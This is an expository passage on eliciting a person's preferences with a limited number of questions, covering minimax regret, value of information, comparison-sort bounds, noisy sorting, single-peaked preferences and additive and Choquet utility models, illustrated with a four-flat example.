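# Eliciting preferences with a limited number of questions

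## The decision, the unknown utility function and the question budget

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants, usually by asking, so that someone else can choose or recommend on that person's behalf. A letting agent does it informally when she asks a client whether a quiet street matters more than a short commute. Decision analysts do it in structured interviews, and researchers in artificial intelligence build programs that do it without an interviewer. The *respondent* is the person whose preferences are elicited, and the *system* is the program or analyst that asks the questions and then chooses or recommends.

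Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives the task a compact form. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of a series of decisions by someone who cannot see the whole state of affairs.) The system has a fixed list of decisions it could take and a list of possible outcomes. For every decision d it already knows Pr_d(s), the probability that d leads to outcome s. A utility function u assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1, higher for outcomes that the respondent likes more, and the worth of a decision is its expected utility:

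EU(d, u) = Σ Pr_d(s) · u(s), summed over all outcomes s.

Given u, a system would calculate this sum for every decision and choose the decision with the largest sum. The questions are about u because it can vary widely between respondents, while the decisions and their effects stay the same. When each decision leads to one certain outcome, as in choosing a flat, the sum is just the utility of that outcome.

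### Preference, ranking and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a *preference* as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". A *ranking* puts all the options in order of preference, with ties allowed. It requires that the respondent can compare any two options (completeness) and that, if she likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). If the list of options is finite, these two conditions are enough for an analyst to represent the ranking with numbers. Any numbers in the right order will do, so 3, 2, 1 represents the same ranking as 100, 2, 1.

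In the stronger sense needed here, a *utility function* also measures the distances between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Her ranking is the same whether she thinks Bangkok is almost as good as Cardiff or hardly better than Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed to measure the difference with a lottery. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until she doesn't mind which she gets. If she reaches that point at a chance of 3/4, and Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 0.75, assuming she values a lottery by its expected utility. The end points are arbitrary (with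 Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4), so two people's utilities can't be compared without further assumptions.

### Four flats and one unknown weight

Suppose a system must recommend one of four flats. Each flat has a score from 0 to 10 for quiet and another for nearness to work. The respondent's utility is w times the quiet score plus (1 − w) times the nearness score, where the weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much quiet matters to her. The system has the scores but not w.

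| Flat | Quiet | Nearness | Utility | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w | above 0.75 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 6 + 2w | between 0.375 and 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w | below 0.25 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 9 − 6w | between 0.25 and 0.375 |

The boundaries are the weights at which two flats tie. A and B tie when 10w = 6 + 2w, so w = 0.75.

Two respondents, one with w = 0.8 and the other with w = 1, both rank the flats A, B, D, C. For the first, A is worth 8 and B 7.6, so she loses 0.4 if she gets B instead of A, which is one fifteenth of the difference in value between her best and worst flats. For the second, A is worth 10 and B 8, so the loss is a fifth of the difference between best and worst. Recommending B would be a small mistake for the first respondent and a fairly serious one for the second, but we can't tell this from their rankings, which are identical.

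If the system had a complete ranking of the flats, it could recommend the top one without knowing how strongly the user prefers it. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) grant this in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* for choices whose outcomes are certain. But they argue that a system with incomplete information will often settle for an option that may not be the best, and that without some measure of strength of preference, it cannot tell how good that option is or whether another question is worth asking.

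### Why nobody can state the whole function

With four flats and one weight, the respondent could perhaps just name w. But most real outcomes combine many attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 2^10 = 1,024 outcomes, and twenty give more than a million. Boutilier and colleagues worked with a car-rental problem of 26 attributes (size, manufacturer, luggage space, safety features and so on), each with between two and nine possible values, for a total of 61,917,360,000 configurations. A customer who supplied one utility per second, nonstop, would need a little under two thousand years to finish. Additive and factored models, which calculate a car's utility from the utilities of small groups of features, reduce this to 435 numbers, but that is still far more than anyone will supply at a rental desk.

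Each individual utility also takes several questions to measure. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) studied decisions about prenatal testing, where a woman can have one of two diagnostic tests or neither, and each test carries some risk of miscarriage. An outcome combines the type of test, the condition of the fetus, the possible loss of the pregnancy, what the parents know, and whether a later pregnancy succeeds. More than 70 outcomes remain after impossible and very unlikely combinations are removed, or 27 parameters if the utility function splits into a sum of parts. The traditional way to measure one outcome's utility is the *standard gamble*, the same method as the traveller's lottery. The respondent chooses between the outcome for certain and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes, and the question is repeated with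 new probabilities until the respondent switches. Even if every question halves the remaining range, it takes seven answers to place one utility within an interval of 0.01. For 70 outcomes that makes 490 questions, most of them about grave medical events.

Chajewska and colleagues add that people find such questions hard and need training beforehand, that a significant percentage still give inconsistent answers, and that they tire well before finishing the list. Clinicians have often avoided asking by applying one "universal" utility function to everybody, which led to a recommendation of prenatal testing for all women above 35. Yet in the model the best course of action depended considerably on each woman's attitude to miscarriage and to having a child with Down's syndrome, which a universal function ignores.

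### Learning enough to choose

Making a good choice rarely requires knowing the whole utility function. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of incomplete preferences, someone who must pick one of five objects and knows that she prefers the first to all the others does not need to rank the remaining four.

Boutilier and colleagues describe several kinds of information that a system can do without. Preferences about outcomes that cannot happen do not bear directly on the choice. No flat on the list scores 10 for both quiet and nearness, so the system has no reason to ask how much the respondent would like such a flat. The system can also ignore options that lose to another whatever the answers turn out to be. A fifth flat with scores of 2 and 8 would be worse than D on both counts, so it would lose to D for any value of w. Finally, the system may not need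 to distinguish between options that are nearly equal. If the respondent's weight is very close to 0.75, A and B are worth almost the same to her, and the effort of finding out which is better may outweigh anything she could gain from knowing.

Elicitation can have two aims. One is to learn the respondent's preferences as fully as possible before looking for the best option, which *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* (Benabbou and Perny, 2017) describes as the common view. The other is to combine asking with searching, so that each question serves the particular choice at hand. With a limited number of questions, the second aim is the sensible one for a single decision. The first makes more sense when the same answers must serve many later decisions that nobody has yet specified, because a question that doesn't help someone choose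 among today's flats may help them choose next year.

### The loop and the budget

Nearly every method for asking only what the decision requires follows the same cycle:

1. Represent what the system knows about the respondent's utility function.
2. Pick a question.
3. Ask it.
4. Update the representation in the light of the answer.
5. Stop if the best available option is now good enough or the budget is spent; otherwise go back to step 2.
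6. Choose or recommend an option.

Many systems also run the test in step 5 before the first question, since prior knowledge may already be enough. The criterion varies. Boutilier and colleagues stop asking when the largest loss the respondent could suffer from the recommendation falls below a tolerance, while Chajewska and colleagues stop when the expected loss falls below one.

In the flats example, the system initially knows only that w lies between 0 and 1, and it asks the respondent whether she prefers B or D. The two flats tie at w = 0.375, so if she says B, her weight is above 0.375. This rules out D and also C, which is best only below 0.25, without a question about C. Next the system asks about A and B. If she says B again, her weight is below 0.75 and B is the best flat for her. (Had she chosen D at the start, the second question would have been C or D.) Two questions are enough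 for every possible weight if she answers truthfully, but a single yes-or-no question is not, because for some respondents at least two flats could still be the best.

After this exchange, much about the respondent's preferences is still uncertain, but none of that uncertainty affects the recommendation. For example, Flat A could be her second choice, as it is at w = 0.7, or her last, as it is at w = 0.4.

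The *question budget* is the maximum number, or maximum total cost, of the questions the system may ask. A limit on the number suits a web page that visitors leave after a minute. A cost per question is more flexible, and Boutilier gives each question its own cost, which covers the mental burden on the respondent, time, computation and any other drawback of asking. A question is worth asking only if the expected improvement in the final choice (its expected value of information, or EVOI) exceeds its cost. He also treats the exchange as one sequential decision problem, because a question that could not change the recommendation by itself may be valuable when followed by another.

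### A set of utility functions or a probability distribution

Systems represent what they know about the utility function in two main ways. One is to keep the *feasible utility set*, which contains every utility function consistent with the answers so far. In the flats example, this set is a range of weights, from 0 to 1 at the start and from 0.375 to 1 after the first answer. The other is to put a probability distribution over the utility functions, so that some weights count as more likely than others, and to update it after each answer to get a new distribution, called the *posterior*.

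The difference shows up after the first answer, when A and B are the only candidates. With a feasible utility set, either could be best and the system has no basis for treating one as more likely than the other. It needs a rule that works without probabilities, such as minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. If the system instead began with all weights equally likely, the average weight after this answer is 0.6875. That makes A worth 6.875 on average and B 7.375, so the system recommends B. But if the agency's records showed that clients who prefer B to D have an average weight of 0.8, the same answer would lead it to recommend A, which would be worth 8 on average, compared with 7.6 for B.

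Whether this sensitivity is a merit depends on where the distribution comes from. Chajewska and colleagues had a good case for using one, because many medical informatics centres collect large databases of patients' utility functions, and this information should not be ignored when a new patient arrives. Boutilier and colleagues reply that reasonable distributions are often very hard to construct for a wide class of users, while upper and lower bounds are easier to obtain and to compute with. They also think a guarantee is worth having for its own sake, because a recommendation that is nearly optimal on average can still be bad for a particular person. They report that procurement clients have objected to automated elicitation for this reason, wanting a firm limit on how much more money they might have saved.

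However, the guarantee holds only if the true utility function is in the set. If the system treats every answer as certain, one mistaken answer can permanently remove that function. A probability distribution can allow for mistakes, and Boutilier's formulation includes a fixed chance of a wrong yes and of a wrong no for each type of question.

### From decision analysis to artificial intelligence

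Economists long doubted that utility could be measured. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that social scientists should use only rankings because they had no accurate way to measure pleasure. Ramsey and von Neumann and Morgenstern reintroduced numerical utilities as a summary of preferences among lotteries, and decision analysts then used questions about lotteries to elicit utilities in interviews. Their classic procedure was to elicit the complete utility function before applying it.

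By the 1980s some analysts were working with less complete information about preferences. *A model of multiattribute decisionmaking and trade-off weight determination under uncertainty* (White, Sage and Dozono, 1984) allowed both the weights and the scores to be known only as sets, which could come from intervals, rankings or ordinary verbal statements. The decision maker could also state preferences between alternatives, from which the procedure inferred limits on the weights, just as a choice between flats B and D limits w. If the statements contradicted one another, further procedures located the conflict. *Development of a Mixed Scanning Interactive System for Decision Support* (Sage and White, 1984) reported to the US Office of Naval Research on three years of work on an interactive system. Cost was one motive for such methods. Another, given in *Preference Programming*, is that people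 may distrust the result if they have to state their preferences more completely than they feel able to.

Work in artificial intelligence continued this line of research and paid more attention to which question to ask next. Chajewska and colleagues in 2000 combined a probability distribution over utility functions with questions selected for their value of information. Wang and Boutilier in 2003 instead used minimax regret and compared several procedures for reducing it with as few questions as possible. Both approaches, like that of White and his colleagues, belong to the incremental tradition that Benabbou and Perny trace. Benabbou and Perny also extended this tradition to decision trees, where the options are whole plans of action and can be far too numerous to list.

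## How many comparisons a ranking takes

A system can estimate in advance how many questions it will need by counting the possibilities that the answers must distinguish. The count is simplest when the goal is a complete ranking and each question is a *comparison query*, which asks the respondent which of two options she prefers. Choosing a good option usually takes less than a complete ranking, but the ranking case shows most clearly how many fewer questions a system needs when it already knows something about the options.

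### Halving the possible rankings

There are n! = n · (n − 1) · … · 1 possible rankings of n options without ties. A comparison query splits the rankings that are still possible into two groups, one for each answer. One group contains at least half of them, and the respondent's answer may leave that group. So after q answers, at least n!/2^q rankings may remain. The system must narrow these to one, so in the worst case it needs at least log2(n!) questions, rounded up to a whole number.

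Four options have 24 rankings, and log2 24 is about 4.6, so the system needs at least 5 questions. For 100 options, log2(100!) is about 524.8, so it needs at least 525 questions, which take nearly an hour and a half at ten seconds each. For n options, *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) gives the bound as roughly n log2 n − 1.44n when n is large.

Ordinary sorting methods come close to this lower bound. In binary insertion, the system keeps a sorted list and compares each new option with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, until it finds the right place. Four options take at most 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 questions, which equals the lower bound. For 100 options, binary insertion takes at most 573 questions, while asking about every pair would take 4,950.

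Finding only the best of 100 options takes 99 comparisons. The system compares the favourite so far with each remaining option in turn. Fewer comparisons aren't enough, because an option that has never lost might still be the best, so 99 options have to lose at least once, and each comparison has only one loser. Counting possibilities gives a much lower minimum of 7, since 7 yes-or-no answers are enough to separate 100 candidates. But a system can get near that minimum only if it is allowed to ask questions such as "Is your favourite among these fifty?", and the respondent would have to study all fifty before answering.

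Comparing more than two options at a time reduces the number of questions. A respondent who picks her favourite from five options eliminates four with each answer, so 25 questions are enough to find the best of 100. *BlitzRank* (2026) analyses how many queries, each over up to k options, are needed to select the top m. Counting queries understates the effort for a human respondent, because choosing among five flats is more work than choosing between two.

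A coarser result can also require fewer comparisons. If the system only has to separate acceptable options from unacceptable ones, it can find one example of each and compare everything else with those two. *Recovering Assignments with One-Sided Noise* (2026) notes that sorting n items of two kinds this way takes a number of comparisons proportional to n, while sorting n items that all differ takes a number proportional to n log n.

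### Seven rankings of four flats

The four flats can be ranked in 24 ways, but varying the single weight w produces only seven of them. Each pair of flats ties at one value of w, and the respondent's order for that pair changes only there. The six ties are at 0.25 (C and D), 1/3 (B and C), 0.375 (B and D), 0.5 (A and C), 0.5625 (A and D) and 0.75 (A and B). They divide the range of w into seven intervals, each with its own ranking.

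| Weight w | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| below 0.25 | C, D, B, A |
| 0.25 to 1/3 | D, C, B, A |
| 1/3 to 0.375 | D, B, C, A |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | B, D, C, A |
| 0.5 to 0.5625 | B, D, A, C |
| 0.5625 to 0.75 | B, A, D, C |
| above 0.75 | A, B, D, C |

Three questions can distinguish at most 2³, or eight, rankings, and here they are enough to distinguish all seven. The system first asks about A and C, which tie at 0.5. If the respondent prefers C, four rankings remain. A question about B and C reduces them to two, and one more question decides between those. If she prefers A, three rankings remain, and the system needs one or two more questions. Without the weight model, the worst case was five questions.

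The saving grows quickly with the number of options. With one unknown weight, n options have at most n(n − 1)/2 ties, so they have at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings. For 100 options, that is at most 4,951 rankings, which a system can search with 13 questions instead of 525 or more.

But the system asks fewer questions only because it assumes the model is correct. Suppose a respondent also cares about balconies and really ranks the flats D, B, A, C, an order that no value of w produces. She prefers A to C, so the system concludes that w is above 0.5. She prefers D to A, so it concludes that w is below 0.5625 and stops after two questions with the ranking B, D, A, C. It then recommends B, although she prefers D. Asking her to compare B and D would have exposed the mistake, but the system skipped that question because the model already implied an answer.

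### Options in several dimensions

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) extends the counting to options that differ in several ways. Each option is a point at a known position in d-dimensional space. The respondent has an unknown ideal point in the same space, and she prefers whichever of two options is closer to it. Weighted sums like the utility of the flats also fit this model, because ranking options by their distance from an ideal point very far away in some direction gives the same order as a set of weights would.

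With two dimensions, the options are dots on a map. For any two dots, the places equally far from both form a straight line, and a comparison query reveals on which side of this line the ideal point lies. (With more dimensions the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the space in two.) The lines for all pairs cut the map into cells. Ideal points in the same cell produce the same ranking and those in different cells produce different ones, so the number of possible rankings, Q(n, d), is the number of cells:

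Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) · Q(n − 1, d − 1), with Q(1, d) = Q(n, 0) = 1.

The formula adds one option at a time. The nth option brings n − 1 new lines, one for each earlier option. Each new line has Q(n − 1, d − 1) segments, and each segment cuts an existing cell in two. Four options have 7 possible rankings in one dimension, as with the flats, 18 in two and all 24 in three. One hundred options have 4,951 possible rankings in one dimension and 12,092,026 in two. For a fixed d, the number of rankings grows like n^(2d), so a system needs at least about 2d log2 n answers. For 100 options in two dimensions, the minimum based on the exact count is 24 answers.

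The procedure for choosing questions is simple:

1. Put the options in random order and take them one at a time.
2. Pair the new option with each earlier option in turn.
3. Check whether the line for that pair passes through the region where the ideal point can still be.
4. If it does, ask the respondent and keep only the part of the region on her side of the line. If it doesn't, the earlier answers already imply her preference, so record it without asking.

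If the system takes the flats in the order A, B, C, D, it needs only one question to rank them for a respondent with w = 0.8. That respondent prefers A to B, which puts w above 0.75 and settles every other pair. For a respondent with w = 0.4, the system has to ask four questions, comparing A with B, A with C, B with C, and B with D. That is one more than halving needs in the worst case, because the procedure skips questions with implied answers but doesn't look for the question that would divide the remaining rankings most evenly.

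On average, though, the system skips nearly all the questions when there are many options. After it has placed k options, the remaining region is usually small, and Jamieson and Nowak show that the chance of a new line crossing it is proportional to d/k². The next option adds k lines, so the expected number of questions it requires is proportional to d/k. Adding these up over all n options gives a total proportional to d log n, the same rate of growth as the minimum.

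This result is an average that treats all possible rankings as equally likely. It fails in the worst case. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements of the options contain a cell with n − 1 sides, and a respondent whose ideal point is in that cell may have to answer n − 1 questions to rule out the neighbouring cells. The uniform distribution is also not quite natural. If all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the ranking A, B, D, C of the flats has a probability of 1/4, while D, B, C, A has a probability of 1/24. But if no ranking is more than c times as likely as under the uniform distribution, the bound rises only by a factor of c, which is 1.75 for the flats.

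Jamieson and Nowak tested the procedure on simulated respondents who never made mistakes. They placed 100 options and an ideal point at random in spaces of 1, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 dimensions, and ran 25 simulations for each. The procedure never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions. However, that minimum rises with the number of dimensions. With 99 or more dimensions, all 100! rankings are possible and the minimum is back to 525 questions. Knowing the options' positions therefore helps only if a few dimensions account for the respondent's preferences.

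### Questions picked at random

A questionnaire with a fixed list of randomly chosen pairs is easier to organise than a procedure in which each question depends on earlier answers, but it wastes most of its questions. At w = 0.4 the ranking of the flats is B, D, C, A, and the nearest ties on either side of that weight are between B and D and between A and C. Unless the list includes both pairs, a neighbouring ranking remains possible. Three pairs drawn at random from the six include both with probability 1/5, while three adaptive questions always determine the ranking.

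Jamieson and Nowak generalise this argument. In d dimensions, each cell has at least d boundaries, and the questionnaire must include the pair of options that defines each one. With 100 options in two dimensions, a questionnaire of randomly chosen pairs needs at least 3,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs to have an even chance of identifying the ranking.

Random questions do even worse, because they are chosen without any knowledge of the options' positions. Only a direct comparison can separate two options that are next to each other in the ranking, and 100 options have 99 such neighbouring pairs. A random list must include about 4,916 of the 4,950 possible pairs to have an even chance of covering all 99. If answers are consistent, the number of questions needed to rank n options grows like n² with random pairs, but like n log n with a good sorting algorithm (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017,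 *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*).

### Single-peaked preferences

Sometimes the order of the options along a line is known, but the distances between them are not. A respondent's preferences are *single-peaked* if she has a favourite option and, on each side of it, prefers options closer to it in that order. Budget sizes and meeting places along a road are natural examples. Conitzer (2009), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, studies how much this assumption reduces the number of comparisons needed to elicit votes.

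His method starts by finding the respondent's favourite option, or peak. The system asks her to compare two neighbouring options in the middle of the line. If she prefers the one on the right, her peak is at that option or further right, so the system discards everything to the left and repeats the step. For m options, this takes at most log2 m questions, rounded up, so 100 options need at most 7 questions rather than 99. Her second choice must be immediately to the left or right of the peak, and one question decides which. Each later place has at most two candidates, the options just outside either end of the block already ranked. The total is at most m − 2 questions plus those for the peak, or 105 for 100 options.

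Little improvement is possible. The last-ranked option must be at one end of the line, the next-to-last must be at one end of the options that remain, and so on, with two possibilities each time until one option is left. There are therefore 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings, so at least m − 1 answers are necessary, or 99 for 100 options.

The flats, in the order C, D, B, A from nearest to quietest, fit this description. Four options have eight single-peaked rankings, and the weight model produces seven of them. The eighth is D, B, A, C, the ranking of the respondent with the balcony. With these scores, no weight produces it, because preferring D to B requires a weight below 0.375 and preferring A to C requires one above 0.5.

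Knowing the options' numerical positions saves many more questions than knowing only their order. If the system knows exactly where each option is and the respondent ranks options by their distance from her own position, each comparison shows which side of the midpoint between two options she is on. Conitzer's system searches the midpoints by halving, as with the weights of the flats, and needs at most 14 questions for 100 options by his formula. If the system knows neither order nor positions, the first respondent could have any ranking. Once it has one complete ranking, each later respondent has to answer at most 4m − 6 questions, and about 3m in Conitzer's simulations.

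Small departures from the assumption can cause large errors. In Conitzer's example, eight candidates are numbered from left to right, and a very left-wing voter is friends with candidate 5. She ranks them 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 7, 8, which would be single-peaked if 4 and 5 were swapped. The first question is whether she prefers candidate 4 or candidate 5. She chooses 5, so the system places her on the right and ends up ranking candidate 5 first and candidate 1, her real favourite, fifth. Such errors can be caught by asking about each neighbouring pair in the final ranking, and sorting in the ordinary way if any answer contradicts it. But this check adds m − 1 questions, which raises the number for 100 options from 14 to 113.

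### Wrong answers

All these counts assume that every answer is correct. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is only a 73% chance that all three answers that rank the flats are correct, and only a 25% chance that all 13 answers that rank 100 options on one weight are correct.

One remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. This works if the number of repetitions grows with log n, but the total number of questions then grows like n (log n)². Wang and colleagues show that a fixed number of repetitions isn't enough, because a longer list involves more comparisons and the chance of at least one wrong majority doesn't go away.

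Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found how many comparisons the best possible method needs. They assume that every answer is wrong with the same probability p, below 1/2, and independently of all other answers. To make the chance of an incorrect ranking vanish as n grows, a system needs about

[1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) · log2((1 − p)/p))] · n log2 n

comparisons, where I(p) = 1 + p log2 p + (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

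I(p) is the most information, in bits, that one answer can supply when the error rate is p. A reliable answer can supply one bit. At p = 0.1 an answer supplies at most 1 − 0.332 − 0.137 = 0.531 bits, so the system needs 1/0.531 = 1.883 times as many answers. The other fraction accounts for the extra comparisons needed to order neighbours in the ranking correctly. There are n − 1 neighbouring pairs, and to get all of them right the system must reduce its chance of error on each to about 1/n. At p = 0.1 this adds 1/(0.8 · log2 9) = 0.394, for a total multiplier of 2.278. Earlier work had established only that the multiplier at this error rate was between 1.88 and 6.21.

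For 100 options, n log2 n is 664 and the formula gives about 1,510 comparisons. This figure is only a guide, because the formula becomes exact as n approaches infinity. The number of comparisons rises steeply with the error rate p, to 4.4 times n log2 n at p = 0.2 and 10.5 times at p = 0.3.

Gu and Xu's algorithm saves questions by limiting where it repeats comparisons. It first sorts a small sample of the options and then places every other option in a gap between two of them, accepting an occasional mistake. It repeats comparisons only between options in the same gap, until their order is nearly certain, and corrects the few misplacements at the end. The number of repetitions depends on the answers. If each answer is wrong with probability p = 0.1, it changes the odds by a factor of 9. To reach 99% certainty about a pair, the system can therefore stop when one option is three answers ahead,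 at odds of 729 to 1, which takes at most 3.75 questions on average.

Knowledge about the options still helps when answers are noisy. Gu and Xu also give a formula for binary search. Applied to 100 options with one unknown weight, it gives about 25 questions for a 95% chance of the right ranking when each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong (p = 0.1). That is roughly twice the 13 needed with perfect answers.

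### Repeating a question to the same person

These results assume that errors are independent each time a question is repeated. This is plausible when each answer comes from a different member of a crowd. But a single respondent who has misjudged how noisy a street is will probably give the same wrong answer each time, in which case repeating the question adds nothing. Gu and Xu note that if a system can compare each pair only once, no method can sort the whole list correctly with probability approaching one. The best available guarantee is approximate. For error rates below 1/16, an algorithm they cite misplaces each option by at most a number of places proportional to log n. Work on this case continues in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025).

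Jamieson and Nowak proposed that, instead of asking about options i and j again, the system ask how each compares with a third option k that may lie between them. If the respondent prefers i to k and k to j, that counts as a vote for i over j. The system takes the majority vote over many such third options, and it skips an option when there are too few third options for a vote.

They tried this on human judgements of the similarity between 100 audio signals, taking each signal in turn as the ideal point and ranking the others by their similarity to it. The procedure asked about 14.5% of all pairs when they represented the signals in two dimensions and 18.5% in three. Its rankings disagreed with the human judgements on 31% and 29% of pairs respectively. Rankings based on the positions alone, which they had calculated from the similarity data, disagreed on 23% and 21%, so the procedure did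 only 8 percentage points worse than its model allowed.

This is a fairly modest success. For 100 signals, 14.5% of the pairs is about 720 questions, more than the 573 that binary insertion needs when the answers are consistent, so the extra questions needed to handle errors cancelled the reduction from using known positions. The theorem also guarantees nothing at this scale, because with votes over 15 third options, as in the experiment, its lower bound on the probability of success is below zero even if the error rate is tiny.

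### Adaptive questions in practice

A constant error rate is also a simplification, since people find some pairs harder than others. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a wrong answer is 1/(1 + e^x), where x is the difference in utility between the two options. This probability is close to 1/2 for options of nearly equal value and falls towards zero as the difference grows. The sorting algorithm Quicksort picks an option at random, divides the others into those better and those worse, and then sorts each group in the same way. Maystre and Grossglauser proved that under the Bradley–Terry model, when utilities are spread fairly evenly, a single run of Quicksort misplaces each option by at most a number of positions proportional to log n.

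One practical method is to sort the options repeatedly until no questions are left, then fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the answers. It was tested on 100 kinds of sushi, using 225,000 comparisons derived from the rankings of 5,000 people. After about 1,000 questions, repeated sorting was as accurate as methods that calculate the most informative question each time. It selected 10,000 pairs in a fraction of a second, while those methods took several hours. A third approach, asking about the pair whose order is most uncertain, did relatively worse as the number of questions grew, because it used more and more of them on a few pairs that were almost impossible to separate.

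In a larger test, on 6,120 animated images with simulated answers, repeated sorting with the Mergesort algorithm needed about half as many comparisons as random selection to reach the same accuracy. That reduction is useful but far smaller than the difference between n² and n log n, which is a factor of nearly 500 for 6,120 options. Those rates apply to recovering an exact ranking from perfect answers. In practice an approximate ranking is often enough, and random selection is much less wasteful for that purpose.

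Adaptive selection may not reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) tested it against counting each item's wins, using two datasets and between 8 and 256 comparisons. Both methods estimated each item's Borda score, the average probability that it beats another item. The adaptive method compares items until their confidence intervals separate, but with so few comparisons, many pairs still overlapped. The two methods were almost equally accurate, and counting was faster because it could run its comparisons in parallel. This speed advantage matters less with a single respondent, who answers one question at a time.

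*PARWiS* (2026) limits the goal to finding the best item when the budget is hardly larger than the number of items. The algorithm uses k − 1 comparisons to roughly rank k items, then repeatedly selects the pair whose result could change the ranking most. When there are several respondents, differences between them increase the number of comparisons needed. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) ranks M options by their average utility across a population with differing preferences. It derives a sample size proportional to (M/ε²) · log(M/δ), where ε is the error tolerated in the estimates and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The sample therefore quadruples when ε is halved but grows only slightly when δ is halved.

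## Choosing the utility model and the form of the questions

A system with one unknown weight could rank the four flats in three questions instead of five, but it recommended the wrong flat to a respondent who also cared about balconies. In general, adding unknown numbers to a utility model lets it suit more respondents but requires more answers. The system also has to choose a form of question before it asks the first one, because the forms differ in how many utility functions an answer rules out and how much effort it takes to give.

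To compare the models, suppose a letting agency describes every flat by four attributes (quiet, outdoor space, sunlight and nearness to work) and grades each attribute poor, fair or good. That makes 3^4 = 81 possible descriptions.

### A value for every outcome, or a sum over attributes

The most flexible model assigns a separate utility u(x) to each outcome x. With 81 flat descriptions, setting the worst flat's utility to 0 and the best's to 1 leaves 79 unknown. The model can represent any preferences among the descriptions, but an answer about two flats puts no limit on the utilities of the others.

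Most practical systems use an additive model instead. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, write it as

u(x) = Σ λ_i · v_i(x_i), summed over all attributes i.

The *local value function* v_i rates the levels of attribute i from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The *scaling constant* λ_i is the utility gained by moving that attribute from its worst level to its best. The agency's model has seven unknown numbers. Four are the local values of a "fair" grade, one for each attribute. The other three are scaling constants, because the four constants must add up to 1 and so only three are free. The earlier example with scores for quiet and nearness is also additive, but there the local values are already known and only w is unknown.

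The additive model assumes that the value of one attribute doesn't depend on the others. More exactly, the respondent must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever each level of each attribute is as likely in one as in the other. Suppose one coin toss decides between a quiet flat with a garden and a noisy flat without one, and another decides between a quiet flat without a garden and a noisy flat with one. Both tosses offer an even chance of quiet and an even chance of a garden, so a respondent with additive utility is indifferent between them. Someone who would sit in a garden only if the street were quiet prefers the first toss.

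If a system assumes her utility is additive anyway, it can make a large mistake. Suppose, leaving the other attributes aside, that quiet and a garden together are worth 1 to her, quiet alone 0.4, a garden alone 0.1, and neither 0. The system asks about quiet alone, learns that it is worth 0.4, and infers that a garden alone is worth 0.6. It then recommends a noisy flat with a garden over a quiet flat without one, which leaves her 0.3 worse off.

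The system could not have detected the problem from her answer, but other departures are easier to detect. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which discusses moral judgements such as who should receive a kidney, notes that priorities that are not separable can produce cycles, where someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. No utility function is consistent with a cycle, so the feasible utility set becomes empty and the system can at least detect that something is wrong. A more flexible utility model would not help, because even the list of 81 separate values can't represent a cycle.

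### Small groups of attributes

A *generalized additive model* (GAI, for generalized additive independence) is a sum over small groups of attributes, which may overlap:

u(x) = u_1(x_1) + … + u_m(x_m), where x_j stands for the levels of the attributes in group j.

The agency could use the groups {quiet, outdoor space}, {outdoor space, sunlight} and {nearness}, since a garden is worth less on a noisy street and less in permanent shade. The tables for these groups have 9 + 9 + 3 = 21 entries. Only 15 are independent, because the first two tables both contain the value of outdoor space, constants can move between tables, and the best and worst flats set the scale.

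This model represents the respondent with the garden correctly. But it makes the same kind of error as the additive model if two attributes interact and no group contains both, for example if she cares less about quiet when she lives close to the office. Larger groups make this error less likely, but a group of k attributes with three levels each has 3^k combinations, so putting all four attributes in one group brings back the full list of 81.

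Overlapping groups also make the separate tables ambiguous. If the system adds 0.1 to the first table for every flat with a good garden and subtracts 0.1 from the second table for the same flats, no flat's total utility changes. So a question about the value of a combination of quiet and garden has no definite numerical answer until the system specifies what the respondent should assume about sunlight.

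### Criteria that interact through the Choquet integral

The *Choquet integral* handles interaction differently, by attaching a weight to every set of criteria. Benabbou, Perny and Viappiani (2014), in *Incremental Elicitation of Choquet Capacities for Multicriteria Decision Making*, define it in three steps:

1. Sort the option's scores from lowest to highest, x_(1) ≤ x_(2) ≤ … ≤ x_(n), and set x_(0) = 0.
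2. For each i, find X_(i), the set of criteria on which the option scores at least x_(i).
3. Add up the increases, each multiplied by the weight of its set: C_v(x) = Σ [x_(i) − x_(i−1)] · v(X_(i)).

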